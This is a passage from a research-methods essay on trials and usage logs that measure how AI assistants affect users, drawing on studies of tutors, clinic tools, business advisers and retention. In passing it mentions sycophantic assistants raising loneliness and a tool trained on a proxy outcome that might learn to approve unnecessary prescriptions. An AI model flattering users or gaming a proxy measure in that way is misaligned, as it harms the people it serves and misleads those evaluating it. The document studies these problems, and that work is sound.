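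A break also changes many things at once. People lose the assistant's sycophancy along with its recipes and spreadsheet help, and they know they are in a study about living without AI. The overall effect could combine the loss of a harmful feature with the loss of a helpful one. If sycophancy raised loneliness by 0.15 standard deviations and practical help lowered it by 0.05, removing both would lower loneliness by 0.10. A developer who saw only the total would not know which feature to change.

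Designers could follow up the experiment by building a version of the assistant that sometimes suggests asking a friend or colleague, and randomising users to that version or the current one. If users are lonelier because the assistant replaces conversations with other people, those given the new version should talk to more people. Zhao and colleagues found that people who were socialising more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end, but they did not randomise how much people socialised, so something else could explain the link. The trial of sycophancy by Ibrahim and colleagues is better evidence about design, because everyone in the relevant comparison had an assistant and only its behaviour differed.

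The effects of stopping may not be the reverse of the effects of starting. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years may have lost the habit of asking colleagues, and may not regain it in two weeks. In the deactivation experiment, loneliness fell more among people who had held an account for longer, but length of use was not randomised, and early adopters may differ from others in many ways.

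### Comparing people as assigned

Some participants don't do what the trial asks of them. Among those who completed the survey at the end of the break, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group fully gave up AI for their assigned period. Leaving out the participants who didn't would bring back the confounding that randomisation removed. For example, someone in the fourteen-day group who starts using ChatGPT again on day six, perhaps because of a hard week at work, would be left out, while someone in the one-day group with an equally hard week would still count as having complied.

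As in the job-offer plan, researchers therefore compare participants by the group they were assigned to, and the difference between groups is called the intention-to-treat effect. For a two-week break, this is the effect of asking and paying people to stop, whether or not they all do. Decision-makers often need to know this effect, because a doctor or an employer can recommend a break but can't enforce one.

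The effect of actually stopping will usually be larger than the average effect, which includes people who slipped. If the 19% who slipped got no benefit, an average effect of −0.10 would imply an effect of −0.10/0.81, or about −0.12, for people who fully complied. Those who slipped on day twelve probably got most of the benefit, so the true figure is likely between −0.10 and −0.12.

An intention-to-treat analysis also needs outcomes for everyone, including people who drop out. Ibrahim and colleagues kept people with incomplete data in the analysis, using a method that assumes missing answers can be predicted from the answers people gave. *Tailored to you* includes only people who finished all five sessions, although 1,107 had finished the first. Drop-out was about equally common in its three groups, which is reassuring, but the kinds of people who left could still have differed between groups.

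### Encouraging use

Researchers can also use an encouragement design, which neither requires nor forbids use of an assistant. They randomly choose which participants to encourage, for example with a message suggesting that they discuss a problem with an assistant.

Suppose 40% of people use the assistant without the message and 60% use it with the message. Average well-being turns out to be 0.02 standard deviations higher among people who got the message. Dividing this intention-to-treat effect by the extra share who used the assistant, as in Levitt's coin-toss study, gives the average gain for the people whom the message moved:

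0.02 / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.10 standard deviations

This result rests on several assumptions:

- Chance decides who gets the message.
- The message affects well-being only by getting people to use the assistant.
- Nobody who would have used the assistant is put off by the message.
- One person's message doesn't affect anyone else.

The second assumption is the hardest to defend. A message about discussing your problems might lead someone to call her sister. If calls like that raised average well-being by 0.01, the assistant would be responsible for only the other 0.01, and the true effect of using it would be 0.05. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error of this kind by five. A message that mentions only the assistant is therefore safer than one that also encourages people to look after themselves.

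The third assumption can fail too. Suppose the message gets 25% of people to start using the assistant and annoys another 5% into staying away. If the first group gains 0.10 from using the assistant and the second would have gained 0.30, the average effect of the message is 0.25 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.01. Dividing that by the net rise in use, 0.20, gives an estimate of 0.05, which is too low for both groups.

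Even when all the assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to people whose behaviour the message changed. It doesn't cover the 40% who would have used the assistant anyway or the 40% who ignored the message. This makes it useful to a company deciding whether to promote its assistant, but not to someone worried about the heaviest users, who would use the assistant without being encouraged.

An encouragement design could help answer the question that the trial by Fang and colleagues left open. Researchers could send a random half of participants a daily reminder to stop after ten minutes. In a large enough trial, if the reminder cut use but loneliness stayed the same, that would be evidence against a harmful effect of longer use.

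### How many people a trial needs

With n people in each of two groups, chance alone typically moves the difference between them by about √(2/n) standard deviations. This is the standard error. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get such a result 80% of the time, the true effect d has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

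Solving for n gives 15.7/d², which earlier sections rounded to 16/d². For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, this is 15.7/0.0025, or about 6,300 people per arm. An encouragement design needs far more, because it has to detect the diluted effect of the message:

| Effect of using the assistant | People per arm if everyone does as assigned | People per arm if a message moves 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
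| 0.30 | 170 | 4,400 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 9,800 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 39,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 157,000 |

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would be too small to notice in any one person but could still matter on a large service. Suppose loneliness scores are normally distributed and 5% of users score above the level that researchers regard as severe. If everyone became 0.05 standard deviations lonelier, about 5.5% would score above that level, or roughly half a million more people for every 100 million users.

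Recruiting 12,600 people for a two-arm trial is possible but expensive. At the rates and average session lengths in *Tailored to you*, a participant who completed everything earned about $56, so paying 12,600 people would cost about $700,000 before allowing for drop-out. *Tailored to you* planned for 380 people per group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. Its null results are therefore good evidence against large effects of personalisation over five days, but weak evidence against small ones.

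Small trials can also exaggerate the effects they find. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 and found 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.045. If the true effect were 0.05, the estimate would have had to be at least 0.088 to be significant. Their significant result is therefore compatible with a true effect of 0.05, and a larger trial might well find a smaller effect.

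Adjusting for a baseline reduces these numbers, as it did in the job-offer plan. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people in each group of their main comparison, which would ordinarily give an interval of about 0.10 either way. Their interval for emotional health was 0.05 either way, probably mainly because they had measured emotional health before the trial and adjusted for it. Halving the interval through recruitment alone would take four times as many people. With an equally good baseline, a trial with about 1,600 people per arm might be able to detect an effect of 0.05.

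### Paid participants, set schedules and old models

Most of these trials recruited through websites that pay people to take part in studies. Their participants are used to following instructions on a screen, and some joined mainly for the money. The deactivation experiment was even more selective because it admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who valued ChatGPT more than that, and those people might have lost or gained the most from a break.

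Payment also keeps people talking to chatbots that they would otherwise abandon. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people gradually came to like the relationship-avoiding versions more, with engagement ratings rising by 0.19 points per session. Outside a trial, many of them might have switched to a friendlier product after two days, before that happened. The result shows how people respond to a month with a colder assistant, but a company that released one would also need to know how many users would stay.

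Participants on a set schedule use an assistant more uniformly than people do in ordinary life. *Tailored to you* gave everyone the same relationship topic each day and told the model to keep them on it. People normally turn to an assistant because something has just happened, perhaps late at night after a quarrel, and they may talk for two hours. Sessions of five or ten minutes a day can't reveal much about the effects of such use. Researchers also can't ethically assign someone in crisis to spend hours with a sycophantic chatbot, so trials are least informative about the people who may be most at risk.

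Participants usually have access to other assistants. A third of the people Kirk and colleagues recruited had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. If people in a group with no assigned chatbot keep confiding in ChatGPT, the trial will understate the effect of having an assistant. Researchers can gauge the size of this problem by asking participants about outside use. *Tailored to you* did this, and its results held after adjusting for outside use.

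The trials lasted between five days and about five weeks, including follow-ups, so extrapolating their trends is risky. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions were more engaging than the colder ones, but this advantage shrank by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate, the colder versions would become more engaging after about 11 more sessions. Only a longer trial could show whether that would happen or whether people would at some point stop getting bored, leaving the relationship-seeking versions slightly ahead for good.

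Trials also take so long to plan, run and publish that the models they test are often out of date. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. A newer model may be better at giving advice, more persuasive or less sycophantic, and any of these could change the results.

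Findings about a behaviour should last longer than findings about a product. Because Kirk and colleagues tested five strengths of relationship-seeking, they could estimate where other models would fall on the same scale. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was moderately relationship-seeking, close to the strength that produced the most attachment in their trial. A developer could score a new model the same way and roughly predict its effects on users within days. This assumes that people respond to relationship-seeking from a stronger model as they did to relationship-seeking from Llama, and a small new trial could check that assumption.

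Finally, these trials randomised people who mostly didn't know each other. When one office worker gives up AI for two weeks, she can take her questions to colleagues who still have it. If the whole office gave it up, her colleagues might have less time to answer, or might start asking her questions too. To measure effects that spread between people, researchers have to randomise whole workplaces, schools or clinics.

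## Randomised deployments in schools, clinics and workplaces

Schools already record exam marks, clinics record diagnoses and shops record sales. When one of them adopts an assistant and agrees to share its records, researchers can measure a delayed outcome that matters to the institution. Institutions rarely give everyone a new tool on the same day. If the order in which people get it is randomised, the rollout becomes a randomised trial with people doing their normal work.

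### Randomising people, groups or start dates

The simplest design is to give the assistant to a random half of participants. But in a school, pupils who have it can pass its answers to classmates who don't. Randomising whole classes avoids most of this, but makes the estimates less precise.

Pupils in the same class share a teacher and often a neighbourhood, so their marks tend to be alike, and the twenty-fifth pupil in a class adds much less information than the first. Suppose a trial has n pupils in classes of m, and the marks of two pupils in the same class have a correlation of ρ. The trial then carries as much information as this many independent pupils:

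n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 pupils in classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same class, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2, or 5.8. Dividing 1,000 by 5.8 gives an effective sample size of about 172, meaning the pupils provide about as much information as 172 independent ones.

The trial needs more classes, because adding pupils to each class hardly helps. At this correlation, a class of 25 provides as much information as 4.3 independent pupils, and no class of any size provides more than five (1/0.2). To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would need about 390 pupils per group if it randomised individuals, but about 2,300 per group (91 classes of 25) if it randomised classes. Adjusting for earlier marks reduces the number of classes needed, because it removes much of the difference between classes.

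In a staggered start, every class gets the assistant, but researchers randomly choose when. Suppose ten of 40 classes start in September, ten in November, ten in January and ten in March. In December, researchers can compare 20 classes that have the assistant with 20 that don't. They have to compare classes in the same month, because marks change over a school year with or without AI. Head teachers may accept this design more readily, since no class misses out for good. But from March every class has the assistant, so researchers can only use the June exams to compare longer use with shorter use, such as nine months with three.

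### Early signals and later outcomes side by side

Several deployments recorded both an early or easily collected signal and a later outcome. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a maths experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students and two tutors built on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor was instructed to protect learning, for example by giving hints instead of solutions.

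Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tested a GPT-4o-based tool called AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's first rollout. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, separate randomised trial.

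In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave Kenyan business owners either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The student trial *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, mentioned earlier, tested a well-being app called Flourish.

| Deployment | Early or easy signal | Later outcome | Did they agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
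| GPT Base (Bastani and colleagues) | Practice grades 48% higher | Grades without AI 17% lower | No |
| GPT Tutor (Bastani and colleagues) | Practice grades 127% higher | Little or no harm without AI | No, the gain disappeared |
| AI Consult, first rollout (Korom and colleagues) | Clinicians gave 94.5% of the responses they rated a thumbs-up | 3.8% of patients not better after eight days, against 4.3% without the tool | Uncertain |
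| AI Consult, later trial (Agweyu and colleagues) | Experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher | Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2%, against 2.0% without the tool | Uncertain |
| Business adviser (Otis and colleagues) | No consistent difference in ratings of advice | Weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse, stronger ones perhaps 15% better | No |
| Flourish (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*) | 58% of users' comments described better well-being | Small gains on some scales, none in depression or anxiety | Partly |

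### Practice and exams

The practice grades measured what students could do with GPT-4's help. Bastani and colleagues found that students tried to use GPT Base as a "crutch", so they did worse once they lost access to it. Contractor and Reyes estimated the effects on unaided exam scores at −0.19 standard deviations for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor.

Practice grades were a good enough early signal for a company choosing between the two tutors, since GPT Tutor came out ahead on both practice grades and the unaided exam. They would have misled a school deciding whether to adopt AI at all, because students using either tutor got much higher practice grades than students working without AI but did no better on the exam.

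An ordinary chatbot can sometimes help people learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI straight afterwards, and a fairly similar 0.21 higher a week later.

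How the students used ChatGPT may be part of the explanation. In the chat logs, 61% of AI users worked with it mainly as a tutor and 9% mainly had it write for them. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays than students without AI, but had no such advantage when everyone wrote another essay unaided a week later. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who let it write may already have been less interested in the topic. The experiment also gave students with and without AI the same amount of time, whereas at home a student with AI might finish early and therefore learn less.

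Expert approval is another possible early signal of how an AI assistant affects users. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM Team and the maths platform Eedi had human tutors check every message that an AI tutor drafted for pupils in five British secondary schools. The tutors sent 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed, and the pupils did at least as well as pupils who chatted with human tutors. The tutors' approval was consistent with the pupils' results, but with only 165 pupils and a human correcting the other drafts, the trial can't show how pupils would do with the AI tutor alone.

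### A year of school instead of a week

Most of this evidence covers short periods. In March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* reported that no longitudinal study had yet shown the real effects of generative AI on learning. To fill that gap, OpenAI has built the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research group. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* says the company built the suite because most research looks at narrow signals such as test scores and misses how learning develops over time. The suite tracks persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving, and grades the quality of students' interactions with the model.

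The largest test of OpenAI's suite for tracking how AI affects student learning is in Estonia, where a national programme called AI Leap is bringing AI into schools. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the programme combines a purpose-built student app, teacher training and a study of whether the app and training work. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* describes a randomised trial there, lasting several months, with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. The suite can also use exam scores and attendance records from schools. OpenAI intends to publish the findings.

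If the trial randomised its 20,000 students in classes of 25, with a correlation of 0.2 within classes, they would be equivalent to about 3,450 independent students. A comparison of two equal groups could then detect an effect of roughly 0.1 standard deviations, which would be enough to settle whether an effect as large as the one in Bastani and colleagues' study occurs across a national school system. The most valuable data would probably be scores from exams set by someone else, because OpenAI makes the app's model and helped design the suite. Exams also measure what a student has learned more directly than automated grades of a conversation do.

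### Fewer errors in the notes, and the patients

In Penda's first rollout, from late January to mid-April 2025, a random half of the clinicians in each clinic could use AI Consult. The analysis covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with access rated about one response in eight, nearly always favourably, and all of those who answered a survey said the tool improved the care they gave.

Independent physicians then read a sample of visit notes without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had used it. This is much stronger evidence than a thumbs-up, but it still rests on what clinicians wrote down. Those with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. When OpenAI's models rated the notes instead, the estimated fall in treatment errors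 was around 20%. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, since a language model had already checked these notes once.

The effect on patients is less clear. About 96% in both groups felt better after eight days, which left little room for improvement, and follow-up calls got answers for only 39% of visits. If the share of patients who weren't better had fallen in proportion to treatment errors, it would have dropped from 4.3% to about 3.7%, close to the actual figure of 3.8%. The result is consistent with either a benefit of the expected size or no benefit.

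In the same calls, Penda asked patients whether they had gone to another clinic or pharmacy on their own, which could have been a misleading measure of failed treatment. In a later analysis, 12.3% of patients who got only appropriate medicines had done so, against 7.9% of those who got inappropriate ones. Presumably some people wanted an antibiotic they didn't need and went elsewhere when they didn't get it, so this outcome may be no more than a measure of satisfaction, even a week later. A company that trained AI Consult to keep patients from going elsewhere might teach it to approve unnecessary prescriptions.

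The rollout also used a shadow mode, in which AI Consult ran in the background for clinicians in the control group and stored its alerts without showing them. This let Penda compare how often alerts went unresolved in the two groups. By the end, about 40% of control visits finished with a serious alert unresolved, compared with 20% of visits where clinicians could see the alerts. The risk of shadow mode is that a system may record a warning nobody sees. One control patient, a young adult with chest pain, died after the system had stored hidden alerts recommending a closer examination. Any trial that runs an assistant silently needs a rule, agreed in advance, for when someone should reveal its warnings.

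### What the later clinic trial added

Agweyu and colleagues fixed the biggest weakness of the first study. Research assistants called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group each patient was in, and the trial lost contact with only about 1% of patients. A panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failures, for example because the patient came back with unresolved symptoms.

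The panel rated the notes better when clinicians used AI Consult. For the treatment plan, for instance, the odds of a better rating were 71% higher. Patients, who never saw the tool, were equally satisfied either way. Treatment failure rates didn't differ significantly, and the estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

In the raw figures, failures were slightly more common with AI Consult (2.2% against 2.0%), but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. This can happen because the trial randomised 103 clinicians rather than 9,000 patients, and chance left the groups uneven. At one clinic, 585 patients saw control clinicians and 90 saw clinicians with AI Consult; at another, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If patients at some clinics are more likely to come back, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between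 clinics. Randomising separately within each clinic, as Penda had done in the first rollout, reduces such imbalances.

Clustering increased the required sample size only mildly. The researchers planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of 0.006 between two patients of the same clinician. Rare outcomes were a much bigger problem. The trial could reliably detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but few tools have an effect that large. Simulations suggested that detecting modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

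Clinicians also often departed from the tool's advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 serious alerts and judged about 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in under a fifth of these cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. The trial therefore measured the tool as busy clinicians used it, which is what a clinic needs to know when deciding whether to buy it. A developer might reasonably conclude that getting clinicians to act on the advice was a bigger problem than the advice itself.

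### The same advice, good for some and bad for others

Otis and colleagues randomised 640 business owners individually and surveyed them three times before introducing the adviser and four times afterwards. About 97% completed every follow-up. The average effect on an index of revenue and profit was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so at first the adviser would have appeared to make no difference.

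Owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did worse with the adviser than without it, while those whose businesses had been doing well probably did better, although the evidence for the gain is weaker. This difference is not visible in the average, but the researchers had planned in advance to compare the two groups.

The explanation for this difference changed between versions of the paper. The 2024 working paper suggested that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in *Management Science*, attributes the difference to which advice owners chose to carry out, rather than to their questions or the advice they received. The adviser usually offered three to five suggestions at once. An owner could pick a generic price cut, which may lose money, or a product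 that local customers wanted.

If that is right, a rating of an answer can miss whether the advice helps, because two owners can receive the same list and find it equally clear, yet one ends up better off and the other worse off. The survey questions about advice didn't reveal this difference either. In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues report no consistent effect on how owners rated the advice's quality or relevance, whether their businesses had been strong or weak. The business results have weaknesses too, since they came from the owners' own reports rather than from accounts or tax records.

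In the Flourish trial, 486 students at three American institutions either got the app or went on a waiting list for six weeks of term. Both groups became less lonely, but students with the app improved a little faster. On a scale of flourishing (a broad sense of purpose and engagement), students with the app hardly changed while the others declined slightly. A before-and-after comparison of the app users alone would have overstated the app's effect on loneliness and missed its effect on flourishing.

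The favourable comments match these results only loosely. They came after six weeks from students who had been using the app, and there were no comparable comments from students on the waiting list. Some of the measured gain could also come from students knowing they had been given something helpful. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it. The trial also shows that researchers who work with colleges don't automatically get the colleges' records. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure students' confidence in their academic abilities and found no effect, but they didn't report on grades. For privacy reasons, they also didn't collect usage logs, and relied on students to copy numbers from the app.

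### Spillover between groups

Spillover occurs when one person's treatment affects someone else's outcome. Most commonly, the control group receives part of the benefit. One Penda clinician wrote that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI." A configuration error in the later trial also briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool.

Learning can also carry over from one study to the next. During the first rollout, among clinicians who could see AI Consult's alerts, the share of visits with a serious alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes. The second trial began in the same chain of clinics four days after the rollout ended. Some of its control clinicians had probably just spent weeks using the tool, and if they kept what they had learned, the trial would understate the benefit.

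If the control group gets a share c of the benefit, the measured effect shrinks to (1 − c) times the true one, and the trial needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many people to detect it. When c is a fifth, that is 1.56 times as many. Randomising classes of 25, as in the example above, takes 5.8 times as many, so it needs the smaller sample only when c is above about 58%. But a larger sample doesn't remove the bias, so a school that needs the true size of the effect may still prefer to randomise classes, or even whole schools.

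Competition distorts results in the other direction. If only one of two fruit sellers on a street has an AI adviser, and she wins ten customers a day from the other, the trial records a difference of 20 customers a day, though the two sellers together sell no more fruit than before. Otis and colleagues consider this unlikely in their sample because they recruited owners from all over Kenya, but they note that the results might differ if most businesses had an AI adviser.

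### When the model changes during the trial

An institution that finds a fault in its assistant will want to fix it, even during a trial. In the first month at Penda, staff changed the prompts, adjusted the alert thresholds and made the system faster. They then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, which fits the timing, but the changes to the tool may also have contributed. The main results exclude the first month, which the team treated as an induction period.

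If both groups run over the same dates, the comparison remains valid after a model update, but the result becomes an average across versions. For example, if the first version has no effect and its replacement has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial that spends half its time on each will produce an estimate of about 0.1, which doesn't describe either version. Researchers can log the version behind every conversation and report each period separately, though these estimates will be less precise. Updates are a bigger problem in trials with a staggered start, because groups that start late may never use the old model. A difference between nine months of use and three could then be due to the version rather than the length of use.

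The safest course is to use the same model and instructions throughout the trial and to report both. Agweyu and colleagues published their full prompt and identified the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. But they enrolled their first patients in April, so either the label is imprecise or the model changed early in the trial.

Fixing a version makes the evidence go out of date faster. The Penda studies, the Flourish trial and Contractor and Reyes's experiment used GPT-4o, and the studies of maths practice and Kenyan businesses used the older GPT-4. One response is to run small trials often. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes trials of Medly, an AI tutor that gives British pupils feedback on written answers to science exam questions. Practitioners run the trials, which compare Medly with pupils' usual revision and are meant to keep up with changes to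 the product. However, small trials miss small effects, so schools would have to pool results from many trials.

### From a narrow tool to a general assistant

AI Consult reads clinical notes and GPT Tutor helps with maths, so researchers know roughly which outcome to measure. The choice is less clear for a general assistant, which someone may ask about a rash one day and a tenancy agreement the next. Even within primary care, Agweyu and colleagues regard the right main outcome as an open question, because no measure tied to a single disease captures what such a tool is for.

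Results from narrow tools also don't transfer easily. GPT Base and GPT Tutor both used GPT-4, but because their instructions differed, GPT Base caused clear harm and GPT Tutor caused roughly none. AI Consult had Kenyan treatment guidelines in its prompt and went through months of testing with clinicians, so its results are weak evidence about what happens when a patient types symptoms into ChatGPT.

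The effects of a general assistant are also small on average, because each one reaches few users. Suppose a new version improves life satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations for the one user in 20 who asks it about a major decision, and does nothing for anyone else. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 157,000 people per group to detect it. A consumer company has that many users, but no school or clinic does.

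### What a consumer company could randomise

A company could keep a random set of users, called a holdout group, on the old model for, say, six months while everyone else moves to the new one. This is an A/B test that runs long enough for delayed outcomes to appear. If one in ten users answers a survey at the end, getting 157,000 answers per group would require inviting about 1.6 million users to each. For a service with a billion users, the two groups together would make up about 0.3% of users.

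The company could study far fewer people if it included only users who had asked about a job offer shortly before the split. If the effect among them was 0.2, it would need about 390 answers per group. It has to choose users by what they did before the split, because a more encouraging model may prompt more people to bring up their careers. Choosing users by later conversations would therefore produce two groups that differ from the start.

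Companies could also slow down a planned release. OpenAI sent the sycophantic GPT-4o update to everyone in about a day. If it had sent the update to users in random order over three months, the release would have been a staggered trial, and far fewer people would have had the faulty model when the problem was discovered.

Keeping a holdout group on an old model has drawbacks. The company must keep that model running, and it should give urgent safety fixes to both groups, which makes the models they use more alike. Some users will notice that a friend has a newer model and move to another service. Two model versions also differ in hundreds of ways, so a company that wants to know why one left people better off would have to hold back a single change, such as an instruction to raise objections before recommending anything.

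Consent is also a problem because most people don't expect to be part of an experiment on their well-being when they open a chatbot. Otis and colleagues faced a similar problem when their adviser turned out to harm some owners. They argue that when nobody knows whether a tool helps, testing it on a few hundred informed volunteers is more ethical than letting millions adopt it untested. The argument also applies to model releases, though it is strongest for users who have agreed to take part and can leave.

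Companies rarely publish results from such groups. The likely reasons are that evidence that the new model made users lonelier could end up in a lawsuit, a null result wouldn't help sell the product, and publishing either could show competitors how the company tests its products. The exceptions have involved outside partners. OpenAI funded and helped analyse the study of Penda's first rollout, and the paper includes the inconclusive patient results as well as the fall in errors. Penda ran the clinics, and a Kenyan ethics committee had approved the research.

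## Reading return visits and usage logs

Any company with user accounts can see from its logs, without a survey, whether people come back. A return a week later happens after the user has had time to act on the answer, but it is hard to work out what the return means.

### What retention counts

Retention is the share of a starting group who are active again after a stated time. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines day-X retention as the fraction of users who chat on the Xth day after their first conversation. If 1,000 people start on 1 March and 200 of them send a message on 31 March, day-30 retention is 20%.

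Small changes to the definition of retention can change who counts as retained. Someone who first uses an assistant on a Monday, and then returns every Monday to plan the week's meals, is active on days 7, 14, 21 and 28 but not on day 30. She is lost under day-30 retention, but would be retained under a measure that includes everyone active between days 24 and 30.

*State of AI* (2026) studies OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It counts people in every month they are active, even if they had been away before, so its retention curves can rise. Some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again two or three months after they started, perhaps because people had tried rival models and come back.

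The number of daily active users is a different measure. It can go up because new people sign up, even while existing users leave faster than before.

### Why people return, and why they stay away

Suppose the woman with the job offer opens the assistant again eight days later. She may have accepted the job and want help with her resignation letter. She may still be undecided because the first answer missed her real worry. Or she may have a habit of going over the decision with the assistant every night. A retention figure counts all three cases the same way, as one return. If she never comes back, she may have settled the matter or given up on the assistant.

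Other signals in the logs are just as ambiguous:

| Signal | If the assistant is helping | If it isn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reopening the same problem | The user is ready for the next step | The first answer didn't work |
| Rephrasing a request | The user is refining a good draft | The reply missed the point |
| A long session | A complicated task is going well | The user is going round in circles, or can't stop |
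| Cancelling a subscription | The project is finished | The answers weren't worth paying for |

Rephrasing can be a misleading sign of failure, even though it looks like the clearest one. The coding instructions in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) treat a nearly repeated request as negative feedback. In one of their examples, a user asks for an email apologising for missing a meeting because of traffic, then asks for the same email with a car accident as the reason. The user may have disliked the first email, or liked it and wanted a better excuse.

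Continuing to chat isn't approval either. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses language models to find people who carry on a conversation while dissatisfied.

People can also use a product more without benefiting more. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week study of a nutrition chatbot, people with the full language-model version used it on more days than people with the basic version, but the two groups' mood scores did not differ significantly. The researchers did not consider the extra days sufficient evidence of a benefit, partly because the full version promoted one of its features more heavily.

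Retention depends on the users as well as the assistant. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people and found that retention correlated strongly with how much people explored early on. One assistant may therefore have higher retention than another because it attracts more curious people. Randomly assigning users to versions solves this problem but doesn't show why they return.

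### Two models with the same return rate

Imagine that a company randomly assigns 1,000 new users to each of two models. Everyone brings a problem, and within 30 days 600 people in each group come back. On retention alone, the models tie. The company then reads why people returned:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returned with a new task | 450 | 240 |
| Returned with the same unsolved problem | 90 | 300 |
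| Returned for another or an unclear reason | 60 | 60 |
| Did not return | 400 | 400 |

Model A now looks much better. Most of its returning users trusted it with something else, while half of model B's were still stuck.

The 400 people in each group who did not return could still change which model comes out ahead. Suppose everyone who returned with a new task had solved their first problem, and the company ignores the 60 unclear cases. Model A then has 210 more users who solved their problem. For model B to catch up, the share of non-returning users who had solved their problem would have to be 52.5 percentage points higher for model B than for model A (210/400). That is possible but unlikely if the two groups brought similar problems.

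Misclassified returns also distort the comparison. If a classifier labels 20% of new tasks as unsolved problems and 20% of unsolved problems as new tasks, it will count 162 unsolved returns for model A and 288 for model B. The measured gap shrinks from 210 to 126, so the company would understate model A's advantage.

A person or a language model codes a return by comparing the user's first conversation with the next one. Returning to the same subject doesn't always mean that the user has an unsolved problem. A student may practise Spanish every evening, and someone who has received a job offer may come back to negotiate the salary. Researchers can check the coding by asking a sample of returning users whether they are still trying to solve the same problem.

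### The case for counting returns

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that "often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

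These aims are compatible, since a good assistant might get many short visits. The argument for counting returns is also stronger than that for counting clicks, because returning takes time and people can switch to a rival. Someone who pays for an assistant and brings it different tasks for six months has seen the results of many of its answers. If its recipes had failed and its code hadn't run, she would probably have stopped using it.

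The argument is weaker when users can't tell good advice from bad, or when what they come back for harms them. In the deactivation experiment described earlier, people became slightly less lonely when they stopped using AI assistants, although they had been using them by choice. A return rate also doesn't measure whether people did what they came to do, which OpenAI puts first. OpenAI did not explain in its statement how it measures that.

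Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, has defended retention as a measure in more detail. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used the share of users who return the next day as their main measure for improving Ash's instructions. They chose it over a depression questionnaire because logs need no effort from users and aren't distorted by people who stop answering surveys. They also cite a study in which people who used Ash more had larger improvements in depression, and argue that researchers can measure the chatbot's long-term clinical effects only if enough people keep using it.

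The link with depression may be due to confounding, since people who are getting worse may lose the energy to keep using the app. Next-day returns are also especially hard to interpret for a product like Ash, because users may come back either because the last conversation helped or because they still feel just as bad. As a safeguard, the team rejected any new instructions that did worse on its tests for safety and sycophancy, regardless of how many users came back.

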